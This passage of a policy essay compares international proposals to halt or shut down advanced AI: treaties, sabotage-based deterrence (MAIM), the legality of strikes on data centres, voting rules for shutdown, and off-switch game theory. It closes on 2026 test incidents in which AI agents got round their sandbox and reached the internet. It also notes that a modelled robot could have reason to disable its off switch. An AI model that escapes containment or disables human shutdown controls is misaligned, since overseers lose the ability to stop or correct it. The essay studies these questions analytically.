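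The two groups also differ on secrecy. Scher and colleagues would stop people from sharing banned research. Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work.

How governments would settle a disagreement is much less clear. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes an episode set in 2031 in which a Chinese company finds a promising way to make AI learn on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, American regulators want it banned, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China gives in. The essay objects that countries sign agreements precisely to avoid settling disputes this way, especially when each could cripple the other's computing, as in this plan. A co-author of the plan replied that the group had debated how much structure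 to impose, would welcome a better procedure, and still thought its plan was significantly better than no deal.

The episode would go differently under the other drafts. Under the MIRI agreement, American inspectors could refuse to approve any sizeable training run that used the new method, and China could not overrule them. Under the treaty, fifteen countries would vote on whether to restrict the research. Both would at least give the two presidents something specific to argue about, though neither could make the losing side obey.

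### What the authors doubt

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Kokotajlo says much the same of his plan, telling Axios that "your audience is probably not going to listen". MIRI's *Summary* argues that many policies gain political support suddenly, and that a crisis or near miss might change governments' minds. It suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then warn each other of major training runs and test ways of checking compliance, and only later negotiate binding limits.

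According to the LessWrong essay, China probably would not see the need for a deal. The essay puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and lists electricity, batteries and industrial robots among the many areas where China leads. A confident Chinese government might therefore not accept such intrusive inspections just to avoid falling behind. The author from the AI Futures Project conceded that this would weaken the group's argument, but said that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up.

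The second doubt is technical. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it then, but they warned that more capable models or new methods could make it less effective. Their draft focuses on training partly because the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem able to speed up AI research much just by running. Companies have since released considerably stronger models. If running models can do the research that improves their successors, governments will have to monitor what existing systems do and sometimes stop them. Scher and colleagues accept that this would require more invasive controls, but their draft does not work them out.

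### Whether inspectors could catch a cheat

A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips is very hard to hide because it is large and uses a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably also find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect finding one to be quite difficult. Their limit of 16 chips therefore depends on sales records, police work and informers as well as satellites.

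People might eventually use ordinary computers to get round the limits. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends the AI Futures Project's plan, says that the plan takes this risk into account. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to roughly double from its present level, governments might have to cap it, redesign the chips so that they could not train AI, or both.

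A more efficient way of training AI would be harder to deal with because satellites can't detect an idea. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers who can publish freely will probably find a method that works on modest hardware. He wanted security clearances for advanced AI research, criminal penalties for spreading it, and Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then learn of any such discovery and could use it in secret. Secrecy would therefore still leave a dangerous method with the two governments best able to exploit it.

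One defender of the plan replies in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that sudden leaps needing far less computing than the leading models seem to be rare. That is a reasonable argument for a slowdown of about ten years. It is less reassuring for a halt meant to last several decades, because a single such leap could defeat it.

### Who would gain power

Critics also fear what governments would do with the inspection system. The LessWrong essay says the AI Futures Project's plan would give governments physical access to nearly everything people do with AI, at a time when people use it to run businesses and plan election campaigns. It reports that the plan reserves computing equal to 100,000 H100s worldwide for a service that keeps no record of consumers' requests. The plan would allow up to 100 billion H100s' worth of computing without that protection, a million times as much.

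The plan's author replied that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, because the public would know less about how companies and governments used AI. He also said the plan would still work reasonably well if it allowed far more private use and dropped its ban on publishing the weights of advanced new models. Another commenter, unpersuaded, argued that governments capable of carrying out the plan could also do so without the privacy, and would have every reason to prefer that version.

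Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that centralises chips and tracks researchers. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and international control as safeguards. Their main defence is that the alternative would be worse, because they expect a private company to build superintelligence and between one and ten people to control it. This will persuade readers who think superintelligence is coming soon, but those who think it is a long way off will see new powers for the state and little in return.

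### What people would give up

The last objection is that a halt would delay useful inventions. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten complains that the plan would hold back AI, which they consider the best remedy for falling birth rates and weak productivity. Someone replies that even without an AI takeover, ordinary competition could leave people with little control over their lives or put extreme power in a few hands. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers" and that people who want the benefits of AI have to avoid its dangers. Even during the slowdown in his scenario, economic growth roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work.

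The MIRI agreement would sacrifice more benefits, because it would stop general-purpose AI from improving at all. People could keep using existing models, and there would be exceptions for safe projects such as self-driving cars and medical technology. But a general system more capable than today's might find treatments that specialised ones miss, and some patients would die waiting for them. Scher and colleagues accept such losses because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The rest gave lower estimates, and a researcher who put the chance at one in ten thousand could reasonably think that decades without better AI would be too great a loss.

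## The view that a state may disable a rival's system

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes letting member states attack data centres in non-member countries as a last resort. Some strategists expect governments to threaten such attacks even without an agreement. Such an attack is the strongest form of unilateral shutdown, because one state stops a system in another state against the second state's wishes, and perhaps in secret.

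The best-known version is called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

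### Why a state might not wait

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics. A country that alone had superhuman AI scientists might soon develop weapons that nobody could resist, and perhaps a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. It could promise to use them peacefully, but Russia, for example, would be very unlikely to trust such a promise from the United States. A rival would therefore see the project as a threat to its survival and try to sabotage it before it was finished.

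They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A country that is a few months behind can now catch up, but if machines did the research much faster than people, those few months might produce a lead that nobody could close. Recursion would also leave humans with little oversight, so the developer might lose control of the result. Even its allies would then have reason to object.

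Hendrycks and Khoja think states could carry out the threat. The large data centres and concentrated chip supply that would help inspectors also make AI projects easy to disrupt, and most companies guard their secrets poorly. A threatened state would begin with limited, covert interference. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down.

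Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the original paper does not make clear whether it predicts this behaviour or recommends it. The difference matters because states may well do things they have no right to do. Hendrycks and Khoja defend both the prediction and the recommendation. They think a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence.

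### What deterrence would need

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) applies a checklist based on deterrence research. A rival must be unable to reach superintelligence without crossing a red line. The state making the threat must be able to explain that line and notice when a rival crosses it, and it must have the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival's leaders must care about that harm.

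Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would try to meet these conditions by having governments discuss red lines, tell each other how they would escalate, and allow some inspection of their data centres. Companies would build the data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Governments would also avoid fortifying them in ways that a rival might see as preparation for a rush to build superintelligence. The arrangement works only while each country's AI remains vulnerable to attack by the others.

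### Whether anyone could see the project in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes American officials could make. They might see China stockpiling chips and attack what turns out to be an ordinary national cloud service, or they might miss a new algorithm that gives China superintelligence without an unusual amount of hardware. The second mistake has a partial precedent. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model developed for considerably less money than leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

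Uncertainty also gives each side a reason to strike first, much as in Salib and Goldstein's game between humans and AI. A government may lose everything if it waits for better evidence and its fears are correct, but it may think it can survive the retaliation if it attacks.

MIRI thinks there may be no clear red line to watch. AI already helps people write the software used in AI research, and its share of the work can grow gradually until humans contribute almost nothing. No single increase would seem worth a war. Governments could demand inspections to find out how far a rival had got, but MIRI points out that they would need a believable threat to get the inspections, and would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

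Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. But the moment when a laboratory stops needing its human researchers may be invisible from outside, unlike a national blackout.

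### Whether the damage would last

Developers keep copies of their work, so after an attack they can usually return to the last good version. MIRI expects most sabotage to slow a project down without ending it. It cites Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's uranium programme, which probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI's author had also watched tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other, and had never seen even physical attacks halt AI development. He admits that this is a small sample, and people playing a game may not behave like governments.

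Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild a data centre or move its work elsewhere. After Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in 2026, some banking operators reported outages, and Amazon advised customers to move their operations to its servers in other regions (Opinio Juris, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, 2026). Training a leading model would be harder to move at short notice than a bank's software, because it needs many advanced chips working together. A finished model is much easier to copy, so disabling it in one place may achieve little.

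Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A threatened country loses its AI programme whether it obeys the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it may as well keep going and hope the attack fails.

An invented example shows how reliable sabotage would have to be to deter a project. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100, its project costs 10, and giving up is worth 0. If sabotage ruins the project with probability *p*, going ahead is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 10 on average, which is positive until *p* reaches 90%. If the attacker also inflicts a punishment of 50 whether or not the project survives, going ahead is worthwhile only when *p* is below 40%. So an unreliable saboteur has to threaten wider harm, which MIRI thinks makes uncontrolled escalation much more likely.

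Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if the rival continues its AI development. The rival would have to spend money on protection, and might choose a safer line of research to avoid provoking further attacks. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know its intentions. This defence is reasonable, but these benefits fall far short of preventing a rival from obtaining superintelligence.

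Wildeford and Delaney think China could probably steal an American model, which would keep China from falling far behind. A supporter of MAIM answered in the comments that theft could count as a maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft may reassure a government that fears American dominance, but it would not reassure anyone who fears that people will lose control of the model, because two governments would then have it.

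### Whether sabotage would lead to war

The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney therefore think China might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by fortifying its data centres, concealing its progress and promising massive retaliation. A government that attacked might also find little support abroad, because people still regard training AI as normal business and missile attacks on data centres as outrageous.

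Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the AI race. They argue that states will spy on and threaten each other with or without MAIM, and that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals. In their view, clear warnings and known steps of escalation would reduce the danger. They expect attitudes to change as governments learn what superintelligence would mean.

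Two of their replies are hard to reconcile. They say MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage deters people even if nobody learns who is responsible. They also say that early, limited attacks would warn a rival that it had gone too far. But an anonymous attack is a poor warning, because the victim may blame the wrong country or mistake the damage for an accident. An attacker that identifies itself to make the warning clear invites retaliation.

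Two proposals from researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, would rely less on threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow anyone's research. This conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A country that could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack, but resilience would help little if the breakthrough defeated every defence.

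### Giving many states a switch

A multi-sovereign variant of MAIM would give smaller countries some of this power. An international organisation would gather most advanced computing into a few monitored sites far from cities and develop AI there. Member states could shut the computers down remotely if enough of them agreed, perhaps 30%, though the threshold could be above half. At 30%, six of 20 members could stop a system. As a final safeguard against the organisation itself, any country with the means could still attack the sites on its own.

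Six of the 20 countries could shut a system down even if the other 14 wanted it to continue, which is nearly the reverse of a consensus-to-stop rule that requires unanimity. The low threshold makes it hard for a group of friendly governments to protect a dangerous project, but six members with a commercial or political grievance could also use the threat of a shutdown as blackmail.

The proposed way of reaching this arrangement is more alarming than the arrangement itself. Its proponent wants European states to warn that they might intervene against advanced AI projects outside a cooperative framework, with missile strikes as the last step. He argues that such strikes need not cause nuclear war, since Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. But Ukraine was already defending itself against a Russian invasion, whereas a French missile attack on an American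 data centre would start a war between two nuclear powers. Ukraine's experience is little evidence of how that war would end. The proponent is unsure whether his approach would do more good than harm.

### What international law allows

The United Nations Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against each other, so a government could break the law just by announcing that it would bomb a rival's data centres. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, by the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, lists three exceptions to the prohibition: the other state consents, the UN Security Council authorises force, or a state is defending itself against an actual or imminent armed attack.

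**Self-defence.** Corn and Jensen consider it "extremely unlikely" that China's AI development would count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were writing about AI in general, while Hendrycks and Khoja have a more extreme project in mind. But even a country that builds a dangerous capability may not have decided to attack anyone. *Predictive Defense Systems and Pre-Emptive Strikes under International Law*, a guide by the law firm ARROWS, distinguishes pre-emptive force against an imminent threat, which many states accept, from preventive force against a possible future threat, which has no valid basis in the UN Charter.

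Supporters of MAIM could answer that waiting for an attack to become imminent makes no sense if superintelligence would remove any chance of defence. Governments have used similar reasoning about other weapons. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, said the American and Israeli strikes on Iran aimed to remove an "existential threat". The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that those strikes violated the Charter. A government that is frightened enough may attack anyway, but it can't count on others to accept its legal case.

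Corn and Jensen think a state could disrupt some AI development by cyber means without using force. The state might still break the rule against intervention if it tried to coerce another government on matters that government is entitled to decide. States also disagree about whether a non-destructive intrusion violates sovereignty, and Lawfare reports that Britain does not accept that a separate rule on sovereignty exists yet. The law is therefore most permissive towards limited interference, which is the least likely to stop a project for long.

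A state that has suffered a breach of international law may respond with a **countermeasure**, a proportionate measure that would otherwise be unlawful, as long as it does not use force. Its purpose must be to make the other state obey the law again. Building a powerful AI system does not in itself break any general rule of international law, so a worried rival usually has no breach to respond to. A treaty limiting AI would change this for its members, because crossing an agreed limit would be a breach.

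**Necessity.** A state can plead necessity even if its rival has done nothing wrong. The United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) require the act to be the "only way" to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The act also must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other states affected or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot use the plea to excuse aggression. The plea might cover a brief, narrow cyber operation against a system that was about to cause a disaster, but it would be hard to use if the operation also shut down another country's hospitals.

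The UN Security Council can order economic or military measures if it finds a threat to peace. Such an order needs nine votes out of 15, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) can veto it. The United States and China, the two countries MAIM mainly concerns, can therefore each block action against their own projects. Russia used its veto to protect Syria from a response when Syria broke its obligations on chemical weapons.

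A war would not make every data centre a lawful target. Just Security notes that the laws of war applied to Iran's attacks on data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain because an armed conflict was already under way. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept (2026) that legality depends on whether the facility is serving military operations at that moment and whether attacking it brings a definite advantage. A data centre that serves the military may also serve banks and hospitals.

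### What the consensus-to-stop rule would change

Suppose that, in the invented Canadian case, Brazilian officials discover that copies of the system in Singapore have passwords for Brazil's power grid. The copies have not used the passwords, but Brazil fears that they will, and Canada is willing to order the company to stop. The consensus-to-stop rule, written as a treaty that covers pauses and requires unanimity, would affect Brazil's options as follows.

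| What Brazil could try | Present law | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Canada to order a stop | Canada may act at once | Canada must wait for every state to agree |
| Block the system's connections inside Brazil | Lawful in most cases | Lawful, unless "shutdown" includes cutting access |
| Disable the Singapore copies by cyber means, without damage | Disputed | Unlawful without agreement |
| Attack the data centre | Unlawful unless an armed attack is imminent | The same |
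| Go to the Security Council | Nine votes and no veto | The same, and the Council's order would override the treaty |

The last entry follows from Article 103 of the Charter, which gives Charter obligations priority over those in other treaties. A Council order could therefore stop the system even if most of the world disagreed.

The rule would affect Canada most, because Canada could no longer give Brazil the peaceful help it asked for. The attack Brazil should least want to make is already unlawful in most circumstances. The rule might make secret sabotage more tempting, because it would prohibit the quickest way to cooperate. Its benefit would be to settle the dispute about non-destructive interference, so that Singapore could lawfully take countermeasures if Brazil disabled the copies without agreement.

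The default would matter more in a dispute between great powers. If China believed that an American company had begun a recursion, and the rule allowed the system to run during consultations, the United States could refuse consent and let it continue. China would be no safer and might still consider sabotage. If the rule instead required a pause during consultations, China could, without attacking anything, get the delay that MAIM is meant to produce. But either country could then halt the other's project by making a false accusation, so somebody would have to judge whether the evidence justified a pause.

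## Whether waiting for agreement is safe

Astronomers who support the reply rule and people who want an immediate off switch disagree first about whether waiting is safe. Leaving an alien signal unanswered for a year while the United Nations debates would probably harm nobody, but leaving a dangerous AI system running that long could be disastrous. If anyone may act alone, someone may act when they shouldn't, but if everyone must agree, people may fail to act when they should.

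### Why the most optimistic judge decides

In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin brought wild rabbits to Australia, expecting a few to do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people at the time could have done the same. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each act alone, an idea goes ahead if just one of them likes it enough, and that person may be the one who most overestimated its value.

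This can happen even when nobody is selfish. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, every judge wants what is best for everyone and acts if she estimates that the act's value is above zero. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and is as likely to be too low as too high. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the true value.

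If the act is harmful, with a true value of −1, a judge wrongly acts only when her error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. She holds back the other 84%. Five independent judges all hold back 0.84⁵, or 42%, of the time, so at least one acts 58% of the time. With twenty judges, at least one acts 97% of the time.

If everyone must agree, one mistaken judge can block a beneficial act. If the act is worth +1, each judge approves it 84% of the time, and all five approve it only 42% of the time. With 193 judges, one for each member of the United Nations, the chance of unanimous approval is about three in a quadrillion. For an even chance, the act would need a true value of about 2.7, so clearly beneficial that a single judge would wrongly reject it only once in 280 cases. Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes as the same curse in reverse. They recall the Norse god Baldr, who could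 leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and stayed there because one giantess refused.

The rules between these extremes do better.

| Votes needed out of five | Harmful act (−1) goes ahead | Beneficial act (+1) fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

A majority is right 97% of the time in both cases, which makes it the best rule if the two mistakes are equally likely and equally bad. If one mistake is worse, the number of votes required should change. When exactly four of the five judges vote to shut a system down, the odds that it is dangerous are 149 to 1, assuming dangerous and sound systems are equally common. Letting the fifth judge block the shutdown therefore makes sense only if stopping a sound system is at least 149 times as bad as leaving a dangerous one running. If leaving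 a dangerous one running is more than about five times as bad as stopping a sound one, two votes for shutdown should be enough.

Unanimity has a different attraction: nobody has to live with a decision they rejected. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) takes this ideal seriously but accepts that holdouts, strategic vetoes and urgent decisions may make it unworkable. It proposes using a lower threshold where necessary and admitting that the decision binds some people without their consent. A shutdown vote is harder still, because people who refuse consent force others to live with a system that keeps running.

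### When the judges make the same mistake

All these figures assume that the judges' errors are independent, but governments deciding on a shutdown would probably rely on much the same evidence. In the invented Canadian case, most countries would have to trust a single report from the company's engineers. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that many expert panels also rely on shared evidence. Adding members to such a panel does not help if that evidence is misleading.

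When judges share errors, the curse is weaker, but majority voting is also a less reliable remedy. If half the variance in each judge's error comes from a source common to them all (a correlation of 0.5), the chance that at least one of five judges takes the harmful act falls from 58% to 41%. All five approve the beneficial act 59% of the time, and all members of a group of 193 approve it 11% of the time. But a majority of five is now wrong 11% of the time instead of 3%. A formula in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows that adding more judges could not reduce the majority's error rate below 8%. If the judges shared all their errors, 193 of them would perform the same as one.

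Unanimous approval also becomes less reassuring, because all five judges approve the harmful act about 1.5% of the time, up from 0.01%. This matters to anyone hoping to avoid slow diplomacy by polling several AI models. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Among openly available models from different families, the average correlation was close to 0.6. Repeated answers from one model were nearly identical.

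Even a weak correlation between votes greatly reduces the value of a large panel. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, the result from a thousand voters is no steadier than that from about ten independent ones. By the same formula, 193 states would also count for about ten. Keeping the voters apart would preserve their independence but stop them from learning from each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) see a fundamental tension between independence and competence in *Jury Theorems*.

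The voting rule may also affect how people vote. Under unanimity, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if everyone else votes to convict. She may conclude that the others know something she does not, and vote to convict despite her own doubts. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that when jurors reason this way, unanimity can produce many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six and found that many people did vote against their own evidence under unanimity, although the groups' decisions did not fully match the theory. If a shutdown required unanimous agreement, a government that doubted the case for it might likewise vote in favor because it assumed that the others had better information.

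Real governments would also have interests of their own. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) models parties that each gain something privately by vetoing a deal but gain more if it passes. If each party thinks every other has an even chance of vetoing, the gain from the deal must be 16 times the gain from a veto for five parties to let it pass. For 29 parties, it must be about 270 million times as large. Governments that talked to each other first would do better, since the calculation assumes that they cannot coordinate their expectations.

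### Whether people should defer to the group

The unilateralist's curse is a weaker argument against acting alone than it seems. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites people who did great good by acting on their own judgment, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if people had followed their principle of deferring to the group. They suggest that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures, or that pressure to conform used to hold people back too much and the curse partly offset it.

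Petrov's case fits the argument about AI better than most, because he prevented a hasty response that nobody could have undone. Requiring everyone's agreement before a launch would have supported him, but requiring it to call off a launch would have been reckless.

Judges who understand the curse can also correct for it without holding a vote. Each can ask what it would mean if she were the only one in favour. If true values vary as widely as the judges' errors, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each judge should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two judges, or above 1 if there are four. With four judges, the threshold of 1 cuts the chance that somebody takes an action worth −1 from 50% to 9%. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise argues that the curse does not afflict every agent. The same correction applies to a country about to cast the only veto, which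 should ask why 192 others disagree.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that institutions often deal with the problem. A single city could perhaps afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, but he thinks it very unlikely that one would do so over the rest of the world's objections. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI fits all three categories.

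### Silence leaves things as they are

A strict threshold for agreement is fairly safe for a reply to aliens because people stay silent until they meet it. They can still reply later, but they cannot recall a radio message once they have sent it. If the signal came from 200 light years away, a ten-year debate would add little to an exchange that takes centuries. Humanity might miss a chance if the aliens stopped listening, but the world would go on much as it had before the signal arrived. The same is true when people hold back an unsanctioned message to space.

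The password-collecting copies would keep acting while people debated whether to stop them. A strict threshold for stopping them errs towards letting them continue, so the astronomers' reason for caution does not support such a threshold here. Launching a system is the closest AI equivalent of sending a reply, because it is the step that changes the world.

The consensus-to-stop rule does not restrict launches. If any of five companies could launch a system with a true value of −1, at least one would do so 58% of the time, and 193 states would then almost never agree to stop it. So the most optimistic company would decide whether the system started, and the most optimistic government would decide whether it kept running. Competition might make such launches more likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the developers who most fear a catastrophe may have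 the strongest reason to race if they think their rivals are less careful.

Supporters of the rule are right that the curse applies to shutdowns too. If five governments could each switch off a useful system worldwide, one of them would probably do it by mistake eventually. That is a good reason to limit how many people control the switch or to make them vote, but neither requires everyone to agree.

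### What an off switch is worth

The value of being able to stop depends on how well people use that ability. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with one robot and one human. The robot may act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. It aims to do what is good for her but is uncertain what that is. The action's value to her may be positive or negative, and switching off counts as zero.

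If the human always judges correctly, she blocks the harmful actions and allows the good ones. Letting her decide is then better than the robot's best alternative, whether that is always acting or always staying off. The advantage equals the average good lost by always staying off or the average harm done by always acting, whichever is smaller. For example, a hypothetical system might have a 90% chance of being sound and worth 10, and a 10% chance of a fault that does 50 worth of damage. The average good is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the average harm is 0.1 × 50 = 5. Running the system without a switch would be worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average, and running it with a perfect judge at the switch would be worth 9, so the switch is worth 5.

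People make mistakes, so the decision rule matters. The next table shows the average value of launching this system under different rules, assuming each judge is right 84% of the time about whether to stop it and errs independently of the others. In the last column, the possible damage is ten times as large.

| Who can stop the system | Fault does 50 of damage | Fault does 500 of damage |
|---|---|---|
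| Nobody | 4.0 | −41.0 |
| One judge | 6.8 | −0.4 |
| Any one of five | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| A majority of five | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Five, if all agree | 6.1 | −19.9 |
| 193, if all agree | 4.0 | −41.0 |

If 193 judges must agree unanimously to use an off switch, the switch is worth no more than having none. With five judges, a unanimity rule still leaves the switch some value when the possible damage is 50. When the possible damage is 500, not launching the system is better under that five-judge rule, because running it loses 19.9 on average and leaving it off loses nothing. A rule meant to protect running systems could therefore become a strong reason never to start one.

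Too many switches are harmful as well. When the possible damage is 50 and any one of five judges can stop the system, they stop it so often that it would be worth slightly more without a switch. A robot built as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe would then have a reason to disable the switch for the humans' own good. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off button. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error, and the robot's choice still depends partly on how well the human decides. Whoever holds the switch should therefore be competent. Nobody can assume, however, that a real AI system would aim to help people as the robot in the model does.

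### When a pause is the cheaper mistake

The off-switch game has only one kind of "off", but a real operator can pause a system and decide later whether to delete it. Suppose that a pause costs 1 in delayed work while investigators find out whether the system is faulty. If it is faulty and keeps running during the investigation, it does 50 of damage. Deleting it at once also interrupts the work and, if the system was sound, destroys another 10 of future value. If the chance of a fault is *p*, the average costs are:

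- 50*p* for leaving it running;
- 1 for pausing it;
- 1 + 10(1 − *p*) for deleting it.

Pausing is better than leaving the system running once the chance of a fault is above 2%. Deletion is better than leaving it running only above 18%, and pausing is better than deletion unless the fault is certain. This assumes that the pause works, the investigators reach the right answer, and nobody steals the stored system in the meantime. A rule that set the same standard of evidence for pauses and deletions would either let people delete systems on a slight suspicion or make them wait too long before a pause.

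Armstrong argues that a scientist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for testing, because later stages exist to catch such dangers. An early decision can be hasty if somebody will check it before the harm becomes permanent. An operator could likewise pause a system on weak evidence if an outside review follows.

Governments face a similar trade-off when they consider halting all AI development. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) weighs the risk of extinction if governments wrongly continue against the lost benefits and the risk of falling behind rivals if they wrongly halt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models rival states making this choice and finds that pausing is in a state's own interest once the risk of catastrophe passes a certain threshold. Both papers concern halting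 years of research, which could do lasting economic harm, so pausing one system for a week should require much less evidence.

### What defenders of protection can answer

The best reply is that switching a system off can also do permanent harm. Deleting it is as irreversible as sending a reply to aliens, and if the system has moral status, people may have destroyed someone who mattered. Stopping it may also interrupt vital services. In the Canadian case, a patient could die because Irish hospitals cannot schedule operations, and restarting the system a day later would not undo that death.

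The first part of this reply is a strong argument against deletion. If the possible wrong to the system raises the harm of deleting a sound system from 10 to 100, the chance of a fault must be above 67%, rather than 18%, for deletion to be better than leaving the system running. The threshold for a pause stays at 2%, unless the pause itself wrongs the system. So the possibility of moral status supports requiring a demanding procedure, perhaps even an international one, before deletion, but it doesn't support delaying an emergency stop.

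Pausing a system that runs vital services requires a higher chance of a fault. If the harm from the interruption is 8 instead of 1, the chance of a fault must be above 16% to justify the pause, and if the harm is 25, above 50%. Requiring agreement also compares better when every stop does substantial harm. In the example where the possible damage is 50, suppose each stop causes harm of 5. Requiring all five judges to agree then gives an average value of 5.9, slightly better than the 5.6 from leaving the decision to one judge. A majority of five still does best, at 7.9.

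Defenders can also doubt that a pause will be short, because a government that fears blame may never allow a restart. If several governments have a switch, they may also undo each other's decisions, with Canada pausing the copies and Singapore restarting them. Bostrom and colleagues warn of such a "tug-o-war" even over reversible acts. A fixed date for review, after which somebody must justify keeping the system off, would partly address this worry.

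Relying on a system makes pausing it more harmful, but it also increases the damage the system could do. Copies that schedule operations can harm patients by continuing to run as well as by stopping. Backup staff, or a partial stop that leaves only the scheduling program running, would make a pause less harmful, so less evidence would be needed to justify one.

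## Whether the world could decide in time

Several times in 2026, AI systems under test got onto the open internet or into other organisations' computers, and their developers stopped them. These incidents show how long people took to notice a misbehaving system, stop it and tell anyone else. Until then, the argument about whether the world could decide in time had relied on invented cases.

### Three weeks from warning to stop

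The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out tasks with many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI describes how the agents got round both restrictions and when its staff found out.

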